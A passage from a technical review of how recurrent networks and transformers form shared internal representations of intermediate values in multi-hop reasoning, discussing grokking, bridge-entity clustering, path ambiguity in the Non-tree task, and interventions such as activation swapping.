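Recurrent networks can also use a common form of a value without merging whole states. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to track the arrangement of five objects as each input reordered them. In a version with 60 possible arrangements, all six recurrent networks in the main comparison went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of two particular objects but not the other three. The positions of those two objects divide the arrangements into 20 classes of three, and accuracy stayed near one in three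 until the networks learned to distinguish the arrangements within each class.

Zhang and Li tested the hidden states from this stage by swapping parts of them between sequences. They averaged the states in each class and found the directions along which these averages differed. Four of the networks had three such directions, and the other two had seven. They then replaced only the components along these directions with those from another sequence. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0–99.9% of predictions matched the other sequence's class, updated correctly for each new input. When they replaced everything except those components, 89.1–99.9% of predictions still matched the original class.

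The states within a class varied, but the later computation mainly used what they had in common. A cutoff on the distance between whole states could miss this common part. But the classes came from an intermediate stage of training, so some of the variation may have been information the networks were starting to use to separate the three arrangements.

These networks started with coarse classes and developed finer ones, whereas the parity network started with a full tree and ended with fewer states. The size of the task is one likely reason. The parity network could give each of its 2,047 training sequences a separate state, but the other task has 60 possible inputs at each of 100 steps, which allows too many sequences for any network to represent each one separately.

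### The limit in transformers

van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging in a one-layer transformer trained to subtract numbers modulo 96. Many pairs of numbers have the same answer, so the network could have merged their states. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much as the number of states had in the recurrent network. The hidden states showed no clear merging, and in a similar test on addition their number kept rising.

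This negative result depends heavily on the cutoff for counting two states as one, which the researchers set at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. A much larger cutoff gave a count of one state throughout training, and a much smaller one gave the maximum possible. The result is also compatible with the grouping that Chang and colleagues found in transformers, because states can share a large component and still be too far apart to count as merged.

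The structure of transformers is another reason to expect them to differ from recurrent networks. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that when each state depends on the previous one, every update must happen in a later layer. Merging two states in a recurrent network returns the computation to an earlier state, but it can't do so in an ordinary transformer, which has a limited number of layers, each with its own weights. Some tasks allow a shortcut that combines several updates. In a two-hop question, a common state for b can help without any loop because only one step remains after b.

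Transformers often track less information on longer problems. Zhang and Li trained one for five million updates to track arrangements of four objects. It reliably gave the exact arrangement for only the first 9 steps. From step 17 to step 100, it almost always correctly identified whether the arrangement was an even or odd permutation, but its choice among the 12 arrangements of that kind was close to chance.

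Looped transformers reuse the same layers, so they could in principle return to earlier states. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained them to track five coloured balls through 2–10 swaps and tested them on longer sequences. The best network placed all five balls correctly at these rates:

| Number of swaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 11–19 | 99.4% |
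| 20–40 | 35.1% |
| 40–80 | 0.2% |

If each swap carried the same small risk of error, the first row would imply about 99% accuracy at 30 swaps. Accuracy fell much more steeply than that, so the computation must have become less reliable as the sequences grew. The parity network, by contrast, worked at every length tested once its states formed a closed set. Jung and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the hidden states had failed to merge.

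*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes that recurrent networks may fail on sequences longer than those in training because the extra length leads to unfamiliar hidden states. In its experiments, networks sometimes started a training sequence from the final state of another sequence, which exposed them to a wider range of states. After 100 steps of this training, they could handle sequences of about 32,000 tokens.

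A network that fails on long sequences may still contain the right automaton. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studied linear recurrent networks trained on parity and three tasks of tracking arrangements, which worked at the training length but failed beyond it. Switching off one input pathway, with no further training, restored exact answers on longer sequences in 18 of 20 networks. The correct states were already there, but the pathway interfered with them.

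## How transformers come to represent a bridge entity consistently

Transformers also move from separate states to shared ones as they learn to combine facts, but this takes far longer than memorising the training data. Wang and colleagues first described this slow learning in 2024, using a random graph of facts. Each entity has 20 relations from a list of 200, and each relation leads to a randomly chosen entity, so 2,000 entities give 40,000 atomic facts. In the standard version, the training data includes all of these facts and 273,600 two-hop questions built from the in-distribution (ID) facts, or 7.2 questions per ID fact.

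### Generalisation long after memorisation

The 8-layer network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 updates. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of ID facts never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy kept improving as training continued on the same data, and approached 100% after about 50 times as many updates as memorisation had taken. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

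Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and a form of causal tracing to 300 training questions to see what had changed inside the network. After grokking, the layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at r1, the position of the first relation. The later layers combine it with the second relation to find the answer. Before grokking, replacing the state at r1 changed the answer very little, but the effect grew as accuracy on new questions improved. Using the logit lens, they found the bridge entity at r1 throughout. The network could therefore already identify the entity before grokking, but it mostly answered two-hop questions from memory.

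Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each method has to store. Memorising takes 313,600 entries, one for every atomic fact and every training question. The two-step method takes at most 80,000, enough for one copy of the facts in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. They argue that weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the method that stores less. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

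The saving depends on the network representing a bridge entity in the same way whichever fact leads to it. About 19 ID facts lead to each entity. If each fact produced an unrelated vector, the upper layers would need a separate entry for every combination of vector and second relation, or one entry per question, and the network would save nothing.

One variation of the experiment suggests that the state at r1 comes to identify the entity more fully during grokking. Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, and many entities shared a part. For an atomic fact, the network has to output only the first part at r1, but a second hop depends on exactly which entity it is. A linear probe read the second part from the state at r1 more and more accurately during grokking, and perfectly by the end.

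The ratio of two-hop questions to ID facts had a large effect on how quickly the network generalised. With 18 questions per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished memorising. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed barely changed how far generalisation lagged behind memorisation. Wang and colleagues attribute both results to how much the network has to store, but the shared contexts of the coverage theory could also explain them. If φ is the number of questions per ID fact, two facts that lead to the same entity have about φ²/19 second relations in common in training, regardless of the number of entities. This is 1.5 when φ is 5.4, 2.7 when it is 7.2, and 17 when it is 18.

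### Three phases of training

The 2024 study did not compare the states that different facts produce for the same entity. Ye and colleagues did so on the same kind of data. They also tested questions that mix ID facts with out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, which training includes only as single facts. They found three phases:

| Phase | What the network can answer | States for one bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
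| I | Its training examples | Scattered |
| II | New combinations of ID facts (Test-II) | States from ID facts form a cluster |
| III | Questions with an OOD first hop and an ID second hop (Test-OI) | States from OOD facts join the cluster |

Suppose that "*Becoming*, author" is an OOD fact and Michelle Obama's birth year is an ID fact. The network can name the author of *Becoming* in phase II, but it can't give the author's birth year until phase III.

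The last column of the table describes one randomly chosen entity, but averages over all entities show the same order. ID cohesion rose along with accuracy on Test-II. OOD alignment, the similarity of OOD states to the centre of the ID group, rose later, along with accuracy on Test-OI.

Wang and colleagues trained for up to 2 million updates and reported no OOD generalisation, but their OOD test contained only questions in which both hops were OOD. Ye and colleagues found that questions with an OOD second hop fail throughout training, so the earlier test could not have revealed the third phase. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, ran a similar test on a smaller graph of 200 entities and also found near-zero accuracy with ordinary training data.

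Zhang and colleagues trained a network of the same design for 3.5 million updates and saw the same sequence, with accuracy on Test-OI eventually passing 80%. To see where the clusters lie relative to one another, they also averaged the ID states for each entity and compared the averages. Two entities had more similar averages if the facts leading to them shared more head entities or relations, or if the facts leading from them shared more answers. Overlap in their outgoing relations made almost no difference. However, few pairs of entities in a random graph overlap much, so the figures for high overlap depend on a small number of pairs.

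### What atomic facts contribute

The network can learn to combine ID facts without seeing them individually. When Ye and colleagues trained a network on two-hop questions alone, it still learned to answer Test-II questions, though much later than a network that was also trained on the ID atomic facts.

The coverage theory can explain both results. In training, two facts that lead to the same entity are combined with the same second relation in 2.7 cases on average, and their answers agree each time. With 2,000 possible answers, facts that lead to different entities would rarely agree by chance, so agreement in even a few shared contexts is good evidence that two facts lead to the same entity. Atomic facts add another context, in which the question stops after the first relation and the correct output is the bridge entity itself. In that context, two facts agree only if they lead to the same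 entity.

Atomic facts can help in this way because "Barack, wife" and "Barack, wife, birth year" produce the same state at "wife", so training on either input adjusts how the network computes that state. Ye and colleagues argue that the atomic fact restricts the state to a region from which the network can output Michelle. The network then has fewer possibilities to search when it learns the second hop.

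OOD facts share only one context with ID facts, the question that stops after one relation. If shared contexts bring states together, removing the ID atomic facts should prevent the third phase. When Ye and colleagues trained a network on only two-hop questions and OOD atomic facts, its accuracy on Test-OI stayed near chance. The merger condition for recurrent networks leads to the same prediction, because it requires the two states to share at least one continuation.

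Ye and colleagues call the success on Test-OI illusory because it depends on this side effect of training on ID facts. That seems too harsh, since the network answers unseen questions by treating a new route to Michelle like the familiar ones, which is the main benefit we would expect from a unified representation.

### The share of ID facts

A shared context was not always enough. Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of ID facts while keeping the total number of facts the same:

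| ID / OOD facts | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | Reached | Reached |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | Reached | Not reached |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | Reached | Not reached |

OOD alignment and accuracy on Test-OI rose together in the first setting and stayed low in the other two. This suggests that the proportion of ID facts matters, and not simply how often atomic facts appear in training. Ye and colleagues had proposed that frequent exposure to atomic facts draws the OOD states into the ID clusters, but every setting had the same number of atomic facts, and they made up a larger share of the training data when fewer of them were ID.

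The proportion also affects the two-hop questions, because fewer ID facts allow fewer possible questions. Ye and colleagues kept the number of training questions per ID fact constant. At the usual 7.2 per fact, training would include about 45% of the possible ID questions in the first setting and 72% in the second. The third would need 86,400 questions, but only about 72,000 exist, so the experiment can't have used both the usual ratio and the usual graph. The networks with fewer ID facts also trained on fewer two-hop questions in total, which may have contributed to their failure. Since the third phase comes late even under good conditions, longer training might have produced it in the other settings too.

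### Looking up the fact early enough

The delay before the third phase may also depend on the layer at which the network looks up an OOD fact. The network can finish the lookup as late as layer 8 when it answers a single-step question, but it has to finish by about layer 5 when the fact is the first hop, because the remaining layers carry out the second hop. Two-hop training pushes the network to look up ID facts early, but not OOD facts.

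*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference in an ordinary 8-layer transformer. The logit lens could read the bridge entity at layer 5 when the first hop was an ID fact, but only from layer 7 when it was an OOD fact. If the network hasn't yet identified Michelle at layer 5, its state there can't match the cluster for her. Part of the third phase may therefore be OOD lookups moving to earlier layers. Ye and colleagues' decoding results fit this explanation, since the entity became easier to read from OOD states at layer 5 between phases II and III.

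Other networks did not show such a late lookup. Wang and colleagues report that the layer 5 state encoded the bridge entity for OOD facts too. The difference may be due to weight decay, which was 0.1 in their network and 0.01 in Kohli and colleagues' network. Weaker weight decay also slowed grokking in the 2024 study, so Kohli and colleagues' network may have been at an earlier stage.

### Patching success over training

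The evidence from cohesion and alignment consists only of curves that rise with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the model, repeating their same-entity swaps at many points in training. Early on, the swaps mostly failed. Swaps with ID facts then began to succeed as Test-II accuracy rose, and swaps with OOD facts began to succeed later, as Test-OI accuracy rose.

Each successful swap shows that, at that point in training, the later layers can use a state from a different route. However, the evidence linking swap success to accuracy is still a comparison of two curves, and after grokking the two measure almost the same thing. Suppose the state from "*Becoming*, author" replaces the one in "Barack, wife, birth year". The later layers then work with the state for the author of *Becoming* and the relation "birth year", which is nearly the same information they would receive from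 the ordinary question "*Becoming*, author, birth year". Wang and colleagues found that, after grokking, the layer 5 state at the second relation does not depend on the first two tokens, and the state at the head entity no longer has much effect on the answer.

A successful swap with an OOD fact is therefore nearly the same as a correct answer on Test-OI, so we would expect the two curves to match even if the vectors for Michelle were quite different. The swaps confirm where the network represents the bridge entity, but they add little evidence that similarity between the states causes the correct answers.

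The experiments that changed the training data are also interventions, and they show that the third phase depends on ID atomic facts and probably on their share of the data. But alignment and accuracy changed together when that share changed, so these experiments don't separate the two either. A more direct test would take a Test-OI question that the network gets wrong in phase II and move its state at r1 step by step towards the centre of the ID cluster. If the answer became correct, and equally large moves in other directions had no such effect, the state's position would be the cause of the failure.

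### Is clustering necessary or sufficient?

Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient, because the network must also learn to use the clustered states in the second hop. The claim that clustering is not sufficient is well supported. The state at "wife" is identical whichever relation follows it, so its clustering can't explain why the same network succeeds on questions with an ID second hop and fails on those with an OOD one.

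Ye and colleagues also found differences among questions with an ID second hop. Early in phase II, the network did better on new questions whose second-hop fact had appeared more often in that role during training. Part of this effect could come from the first hop, because facts that often serve as second hops tend to belong to entities that many other facts lead to, and those entities may have tighter clusters.

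Ye and colleagues rely mainly on two cases in which cohesion settled early and accuracy rose later. In one, a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained on the same data, and its ID cohesion levelled off while accuracy on Test-II was still rising gradually. However, if all the states in the larger model shared a large component, cohesion would be high before any real clusters had formed. Alignment and accuracy on Test-OI fluctuated a great deal in this model, but they did so together.

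The other case is a three-hop task, in which the network has to go through two intermediate entities. The task used 1,000 entities, 10,000 atomic facts (80% of them ID) and 120,000 training questions. Ye and colleagues measured cohesion for the first intermediate entity at the first relation in layer 5, and for the second at the second relation in layer 6. As in the two-hop task, the network learned to handle an OOD fact only in the first hop, and alignment closely followed accuracy on those questions. Ye and colleagues write in the main text that cohesion settles early while accuracy rises gradually, but in the appendix they write that the two rise together. The three-hop task is therefore weak evidence that clustering comes first.

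*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer delay in a looped transformer, although it used the logit lens instead of a clustering measure. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 updates. Over the next 200,000, it began to identify the bridge entity consistently in new OOD questions. Its answers to those questions became reliable only after more than a million updates.

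The claim that clustering is necessary has less support. Cohesion and accuracy rose together in the small network, but this doesn't rule out other solutions. The parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe kept several separate states for the same value and still generalised perfectly. A transformer could likewise have two unrelated clusters for Michelle and answer correctly from both, provided training had paired each cluster with enough second relations. If the two clusters were perpendicular and equal in size, cohesion would be only about 0.7. Generalisation strictly requires only that the later layers respond correctly to every form of the value.

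He and colleagues also trained a looped transformer that seems to work without representing a bridge entity. After they added training questions that used the OOD facts as second hops, the network eventually answered new OOD questions correctly, but the logit lens did not find the right bridge entity in its middle layers. States can group by value without resembling the value's token, as they did in the networks of Chang and colleagues, so this result doesn't show that clustering is unnecessary. The network was less flexible than those with a readable bridge entity. After further training on new facts, it memorised them but failed to combine them with old ones, whereas the other networks could often use a new fact as the first hop straight away.

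## When one input affects the answer by two routes

In the questions so far, the inputs to the first step affect the answer only through the intermediate value. Once we know that Barack's wife is Michelle, we can give her birth year without thinking about Barack again. The answer to "Is Barack's wife older than he is?" depends on Barack twice, first to find Michelle and then to compare their ages. "Is Sasha's mother older than she is?" also leads to Michelle, but the answer is yes instead of no, so knowing that the first step gave Michelle is not enough to answer either question.

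Chang and colleagues study this path ambiguity with their Non-tree task, where t = f2(b, x2, x3). With 50 tokens, f2 has 125,000 random entries instead of 2,500 because it takes three inputs rather than two.

### Which pairs still behave alike

In the earlier example, the pairs (1, 2), (5, 2) and (3, 5) all give b = 4. In the Non-tree task, their answers might be:

| Pair | b | x2 | Answer if x3 = 3 | Answer if x3 = 5 |
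|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (5, 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 5) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Only the first two pairs use the same entries of f2. The pair (3, 5) agrees with them when the final token is 5, but only by chance.

Two pairs with the same b are therefore interchangeable only if they also have the same x2. In terms of its answers, Non-tree is a two-hop task whose intermediate value is the combination (b, x2), which has 2,500 possible values. Chang and colleagues predicted that networks would group their hidden states by this combination rather than by b alone. The merger condition for recurrent networks leads to the same prediction, since two states can merge only if all their future outputs match.

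### How much evidence is left

We can estimate from the task's design how much this reduces the evidence for treating pairs alike. Training uses 70% of the entries in f1, or 1,750 pairs. In the two-hop task, these are divided among 50 values of b, so each pair has about 34 partners that give the same b. In the Non-tree task, a partner must also have the same x2. Only about 34 other training pairs have the same x2, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same b. A pair therefore has 0.7 partners on average, and about half of all pairs have none.

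With 10,000 training examples, a typical pair would have these numbers of links to other pairs:

| Required shared contexts | Correct links, two-hop | Correct links, Non-tree | False links, either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 21 | about 0.4 | about 12 |
| 2 | about 8 | about 0.2 | fewer than 0.1 |

If one shared context were enough to link two pairs, false links in the Non-tree task would outnumber correct ones by about 30 to 1. Requiring two shared contexts removes nearly all the false links but leaves most pairs with no link.

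A pair without a partner also creates a problem. Suppose (1, 2) were the only pair in use with b = 4 and x2 = 2, and training left out (1, 2, 5). No other input in the pool would use the entry f2(4, 2, 5), and because the table is random, no learner could work out the answer.

Even with 50,000 training examples, about 57% of the remaining inputs would be unanswerable for this reason. A perfect learner tested on all the remaining inputs would score about 44%, including lucky guesses. One of the networks reached 96%, so the test must have left out the unanswerable inputs. This fits the paper's definition of the in-domain test, which includes only inputs whose two table entries were both used in training.

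### Slow learning in every network tested

Chang and colleagues trained their 8-layer network on up to 50,000 examples of each task and tested it 100 passes after it reached 99% accuracy on the training data. Test accuracy on the Non-tree task never jumped suddenly the way it did near 20,000 examples on the two-hop task, and it was still below 100% with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples.

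A network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the usual one with 96 million. A small Mamba network showed the same trend. Much longer training did help. After 36,000 passes through the 50,000 examples, the 8-layer network answered 96% of new inputs correctly.

Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity a structural barrier because neither a larger network nor a different architecture removed it. The 96% result shows that the barrier is mainly a matter of training time, at least when the network has nearly all the data. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment yet, so these results come from one implementation.

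### Two routes, or too many table entries?

A network has far more to learn in the Non-tree task, so a training set of 50,000 out of 61,000 is less generous than it sounds. The table compares the two tasks at this training size, using estimates from the task design.

| | Two-hop | Non-tree |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples for each f2 entry used | 29 | 1.3 |
| Entries needed to memorise every training answer | 50,000 | 50,000 |
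| Entries needed to store f1 and the used part of f2 | 3,500 | 40,000 |

Wang and colleagues attributed grokking to the storage a network saves when it stops memorising whole questions and starts answering them in two steps. By this count, the saving is 93% in the two-hop task but only 20% in the Non-tree task. If training favours solutions that store less, it should favour the two-step solution only weakly in the Non-tree task. This could explain why learning is slow and why a larger network doesn't help, since extra capacity doesn't increase the saving.

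The coverage theory explains the failures with small training sets well. Chang and colleagues calculated that, at the same training size, fewer test inputs are covered in the Non-tree task than in the two-hop task. But with 50,000 examples, two partners would share about 23 final tokens, and networks in the two-hop task quite easily learned inputs with four or five shared contexts. Every answerable test input has at least one partner, so nearly all should be well covered. If so, poor coverage doesn't explain why the network still needed such long training. The number of partners, or the small saving in storage, may matter as well as the number of contexts that two partners share.

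A two-hop control task in which f1 has 2,500 possible outputs instead of 50 would separate the effect of the second route from that of the larger table. Each pair would again have about 0.7 partners and f2 would again have 125,000 entries, but x2 would affect the answer only through b. If networks learned this task just as slowly, the difficulty would come from the number of intermediate values, not from the two routes.

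Another experiment could vary the direct effect of x2 gradually by sorting the tokens into classes and giving f2 the class of x2 instead of x2 itself. With one class this is the ordinary two-hop task, and with 50 it is Non-tree. Five classes would leave each pair with about seven partners. If difficulty depends on the number of partners, it should change gradually as the number of classes rises.

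### The hidden states of the successful network

For the network that reached 96%, Chang and colleagues compared the intra-inter cosine gap under two groupings:

| Grouping | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| b | 0.01 |
| b and x2 together | 0.18 |

They conclude that the network formed a separate representation of b for each x2. The gap of 0.01 is good evidence that b does not account for a large common part of the states. In the two-hop task, the corresponding gap was 0.28 to 0.50 for inputs covered by the training data.

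The gap of 0.18 is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues call it high, but it is lower than any of those two-hop values, and part of it may come from x2 alone or from repeated pairs. Grouping by x2 alone and counting each pair once would show how much of the gap could be due to b.

Chang and colleagues also used causal tracing with inputs that changed b, changed x2 but kept b the same, or changed both. In every case, the states at both x1 and x2 strongly affected the answer. In the two-hop task, by contrast, the effect was concentrated at the position where states grouped by b. They infer that the Non-tree network uses the two input tokens directly, without first reducing them to b.

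The tracing supports this more strongly at some layers than at others. If only x1 changes, the two inputs differ only at the first position in the lowest layers, so replacing the state there must have an effect in any network that gets the answers right. An effect at x1 in the middle layers would be more informative, because by then a two-hop network has usually moved the relevant information to the second position.

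The tracing also does not compare partners, which would be the natural test of grouping by (b, x2). One could run (1, 2, 5), replace the state at the second position with the one from (5, 2), and check that the answer stays the same. The state from (3, 5) should instead change the answer to the one for (3, 5, 5), unless the two answers are equal. The test would be informative only if the network had combined the first two tokens by the layer of the swap.

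### Why answers alone cannot fix a common value

Even if we found no trace of a common b with better tests, there is a simple argument that this would not mean the network had failed to find the true intermediate value.

Take the column of f1 for x2 = 5 and exchange the values 4 and 1. The pair (3, 5) now gives 1 instead of 4, and (4, 5) gives 4 instead of 1. Then make the matching exchange in f2, but only in the entries with x2 = 5:

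new f2(1, 5, x3) = old f2(4, 5, x3)

new f2(4, 5, x3) = old f2(1, 5, x3)

Every input has the same answer as before the exchange. But (1, 2) no longer has the same intermediate value as (3, 5), and now has the same one as (4, 5).

We can make such an exchange separately for each x2. More generally, we can choose a separate reordering π of the 50 values for each x2. If f1 outputs π(b) and f2 reverses π before it looks up the answer, every answer stays the same. The training answers therefore contain no information about which version of the task the researcher used to generate them.

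The two-hop task has much less of this freedom. Its f2 doesn't receive x2, so it can't reverse a different reordering for each context. Any renaming of the values must be the same throughout the task, which leaves the groups unchanged. The answers therefore determine that (1, 2) and (3, 5) are in the same group, while in the Non-tree task this depends only on how the researcher wrote the tables.

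Chang and colleagues' measurement may well be right, but their description of the result as a failure to unify the "true" intermediate state is too strong. A network trained only on answers cannot learn which values in different contexts the researcher gave the same name. It could represent those values in the same way by chance, but doing so would not help it answer any question.

A low gap by b also doesn't show that the network uses unrelated vectors in each context. A network could reuse the same 50 vectors for intermediate values with every x2, but assign them to values of b in a different order each time. Grouping its states by the researcher's b would give a gap of about 0.02, close to the reported 0.01, while grouping by (b, x2) would give a gap close to 1. To detect such a code, a researcher could subtract the average state for each x2 and count the distinct clusters that remain.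 There would be about 50 if the network reused its vectors, and up to about 1,270 if every (b, x2) combination in use had its own vector.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes between a network that responds systematically to new combinations and one whose internal representations are systematic. In the Non-tree task, a network could behave systematically without systematic representations, answering every question correctly without any common representation of b.

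Chang and colleagues also suggest that path ambiguity makes tools such as the logit lens unreliable. But the lens failed in their standard two-hop networks too, so a failure in the Non-tree task wouldn't by itself indicate separate representations.

### Writing the intermediate value out

The freedom to rename values disappears if the network has to state b. In chain-of-thought training, it writes the intermediate values before the answer, so the correct output for (1, 2, 5) in the two-hop task is 4 followed by 2. Chang and colleagues measured how the required amount of training data grew with the number of tokens, and fitted these exponents:

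| Task | Answer only | With intermediate values |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| Three-hop | 2.58 | 1.76 |
| Five-hop | not reported | 1.80 |

They describe the exponents as nearly identical when intermediate values are written out, and suggest that writing the values turns a long problem into a series of single lookups. If so, we would expect an exponent of about 2 for any number of steps, because each table has n² entries and each training example gives practice on one entry per table. Some of the measured exponents are above 2 and others are below it.

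The differences between them are not much larger than the possible measurement error, which was about 0.2 for the original two-hop experiment. An exponent slightly below 2 is also possible in principle, because the in-domain test leaves out table entries that never occurred in training. The large drop for three hops is more convincing than the small drop for two hops.

Writing b improved accuracy in the Non-tree task but did not make it perfect, while accuracy in the two-hop task was perfect under the same conditions. The first step is the same lookup in both tasks, with the same amount of practice, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the second step.

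For that step, the network has to use b, x2 and x3 and ignore x1. It can learn that x1 no longer matters only from examples that share b, x2 and x3 but differ in x1. In the Non-tree task, we estimate that about 11% of training examples have such a match in a training set of 10,000, and 43% in a set of 50,000. In the two-hop task, even with 10,000 examples, nearly every one has a match with the same x3 and the same b from a different pair. The network can therefore fit most of the Non-tree data equally well if it continues to use x1.

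Chang and colleagues instead suggest that the errors occur because writing b does not give enough evidence that pairs with the same b should have the same second-step output. In this task, however, those outputs should usually differ when x2 differs. The network lacks evidence about x1. It already has direct evidence that b has one meaning across contexts, because it must write the same token for every pair with b = 4.

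Networks can learn to ignore irrelevant tokens when training provides enough variety. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained small transformers only on short pieces of letter chains, mixed with unrelated letters that had random values. Each letter's value in a chain is the previous one's plus or minus a constant, such as A = 100 and B = 101. The tests used whole chains of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

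When given the correct earlier steps of a full chain, the transformers produced the right next value even though they had never seen the whole chain. They rarely put the letters in the right order by themselves, but did so much more often after seeing worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Wang attribute the correct values to attention, which retrieved the value of the preceding letter in the chain from among the other letters.

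This task differs from Non-tree in two important ways. Adding a constant is a regular operation, so the network doesn't have to memorise a separate random answer for every case. Each letter in the chain also affects the final result only through the next letter, so there is no second route. The experiment shows that written values can carry over to new chains, but not that they would do so when an earlier input is used again.

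### Carrying two things at once

Chang and colleagues also compared hidden states at the position of b in networks trained to write b out. In the two-hop task, grouping the states by b and by (b, x2) gave similar gaps. In the Non-tree task, grouping by (b, x2) gave a clearly larger gap at every layer. They conclude that the Non-tree states still depended partly on context and that the network had no disentangled representation of b, meaning one separate from the context.

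The difference between the tasks is real, but a network with a fully shared b would probably show it too. After the network writes b, it reads that token back as input, so all states for the same b start from the same token vector at that position. To predict the answer in the Non-tree task, the network must then also use x2 and x3. Any state that contains both b and x2 gives a higher gap under the finer grouping, as the additive code did in the earlier calculation. In the two-hop task, the network no longer needs x2 at this point, so there is no reason for the finer grouping to help.

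We would therefore expect a network that solves the task properly to show a larger gap under the finer grouping. We would doubt that the network has a common representation of b if states sharing only b were no more similar than states sharing neither b nor x2, and if a probe for b trained on some values of x2 failed on the others.

Finding b with a probe would still not show that the network uses it. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers that answered questions about a left and a right object. Their training left out questions about the right object's shape. In two versions, a linear probe could read the information needed for those questions from the hidden states with about 95% accuracy. But the networks answered with the left object's shape in 71% and 87% of the cases where the two shapes could be told apart. Changing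 the right object in the input hardly affected the answer, but changing the left object usually changed it.

For a network that writes b, a suitable intervention would replace only the part of the state that represents b. Suppose a researcher uses states with x2 = 5 to find the directions that distinguish values of b. In a run with b = 4 and x2 = 2, they then replace the components along those directions with the ones for b = 1. If the answer becomes f2(1, 2, x3), the later layers can combine a representation of b taken from one context with the x2 of another. The test should use only entries of f2 that occurred in training, since the network can't be expected to compute the others correctly.

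### When the second step has structure

With a random f2, a common b offers no advantage in the second step. What the network learns about b = 4 when x2 is 2 is of no use when x2 is 5, because the answers come from unrelated entries. Most practical tasks are less arbitrary. Suppose instead that

t = g(b, x3) + x2

where g is a random table with two inputs and the sum wraps around after 50. Now x2 still affects the answer by two routes, but there are only 2,500 entries to learn in the second step. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 5) always give answers that differ by 3, so a network that represents b = 4 in the same way for both can use each one's training examples to answer questions about the other.

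This is also a reason to expect the network to use one set of names for b. If we exchange 4 and 1 only when x2 = 5, the answers can stay the same, but we need a separate table for that value of x2 instead of a single table g. The answers still don't strictly rule out this more complicated description, but a learner that favours simple solutions should settle on a common b, up to a single renaming for the whole task.

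The coverage theory doesn't predict this kind of generalisation, because (1, 2) and (3, 5) never give the same answer in a shared context. A network that succeeded across contexts would have to use a property of addition, which Chang and colleagues count as a separate mechanism. The most informative next experiment would be to compare the random f2 with this structured one, using the same number of tokens and training examples. If states grouped by b in the structured task but not in the random one, having two routes would not by itself prevent a common representation. If states with the same b were still separated by x2 in the structured task, the argument that path ambiguity is a barrier would be much stronger.

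The question about Barack's wife is closer to the structured case. We use the same birth year for Michelle whether we compare her with Barack or with Sasha. A network that represented her separately for each comparison would have to learn that year many times. The Non-tree results are therefore weak evidence about what language models do with such questions.

### Longer tasks that branch and rejoin

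Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may contribute to language models' difficulty with planning, where one intermediate result can affect several later steps. Their experiments don't test this, and the rules of a planning problem usually have structure that a random table lacks.

Some later work tests pretrained models on tasks of this general shape. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describe a task as a graph in which each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow shows that one result is needed for the next step. They compare three kinds of graph:

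- a chain that repeats one skill, such as inserting items into a list;
- a chain that mixes skills, such as inserting and deleting;
- a graph that branches and later merges, for which they used the construction of a segment tree, a data structure that stores summaries of sections of a list.

They trained two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. One version was trained only on single steps and the other on whole tasks. They trained both on problems of length 5–10 and tested them on problems of length up to 30.

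On the branching task, both versions did almost perfectly on single steps. On whole tasks, the version trained on single steps was hardly better than the original model, and its accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Training on whole tasks helped a great deal, though accuracy still fell sharply with length. He, Li and colleagues conclude that combining results from separate branches is a greater obstacle than length or switching between skills.

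This fits the idea that rejoining routes are difficult, but there are other explanations. Training on single steps also transferred poorly to the two kinds of chain, where no routes rejoin, so part of the problem is avoiding errors over a long computation. The branching task also differs from the chains in the skills it requires and its data structure, as well as in the shape of its graph.

Branches can also merge without creating path ambiguity. In the parallel two-hop task, two branches meet at the last step, but each input has only one route to the answer. The states in Chang and colleagues' networks were grouped by both intermediate values. In a segment tree, too, each number in the list usually contributes to a given summary through one branch. Isolating path ambiguity would require two versions of a branching task with the same number of steps and merges, only one of which reuses an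 earlier input. He, Li and colleagues measured accuracy but did not examine hidden states, so their results also do not show whether the model represented an intermediate result in the same way in every branch that used it.

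## Why a consistent intermediate value is not enough for new combinations

Networks that represent the intermediate entity b consistently still fail on a large class of new questions, even when they have learned both facts. This happens even though a common form of b should help a great deal when a question has no path ambiguity.

Suppose "Barack, wife" is an in-distribution (ID) fact and "Michelle, birthplace" is an out-of-distribution (OOD) fact, which appears in training only as a single-step question. The network can name Barack's wife and give Michelle's birthplace, but it can't give the birthplace of Barack's wife. In Zhang and colleagues' network, accuracy on these questions (Test-IO) stayed near chance, as did accuracy when both facts were OOD (Test-OO). The network did learn to answer questions where only the first fact was OOD (Test-OI).

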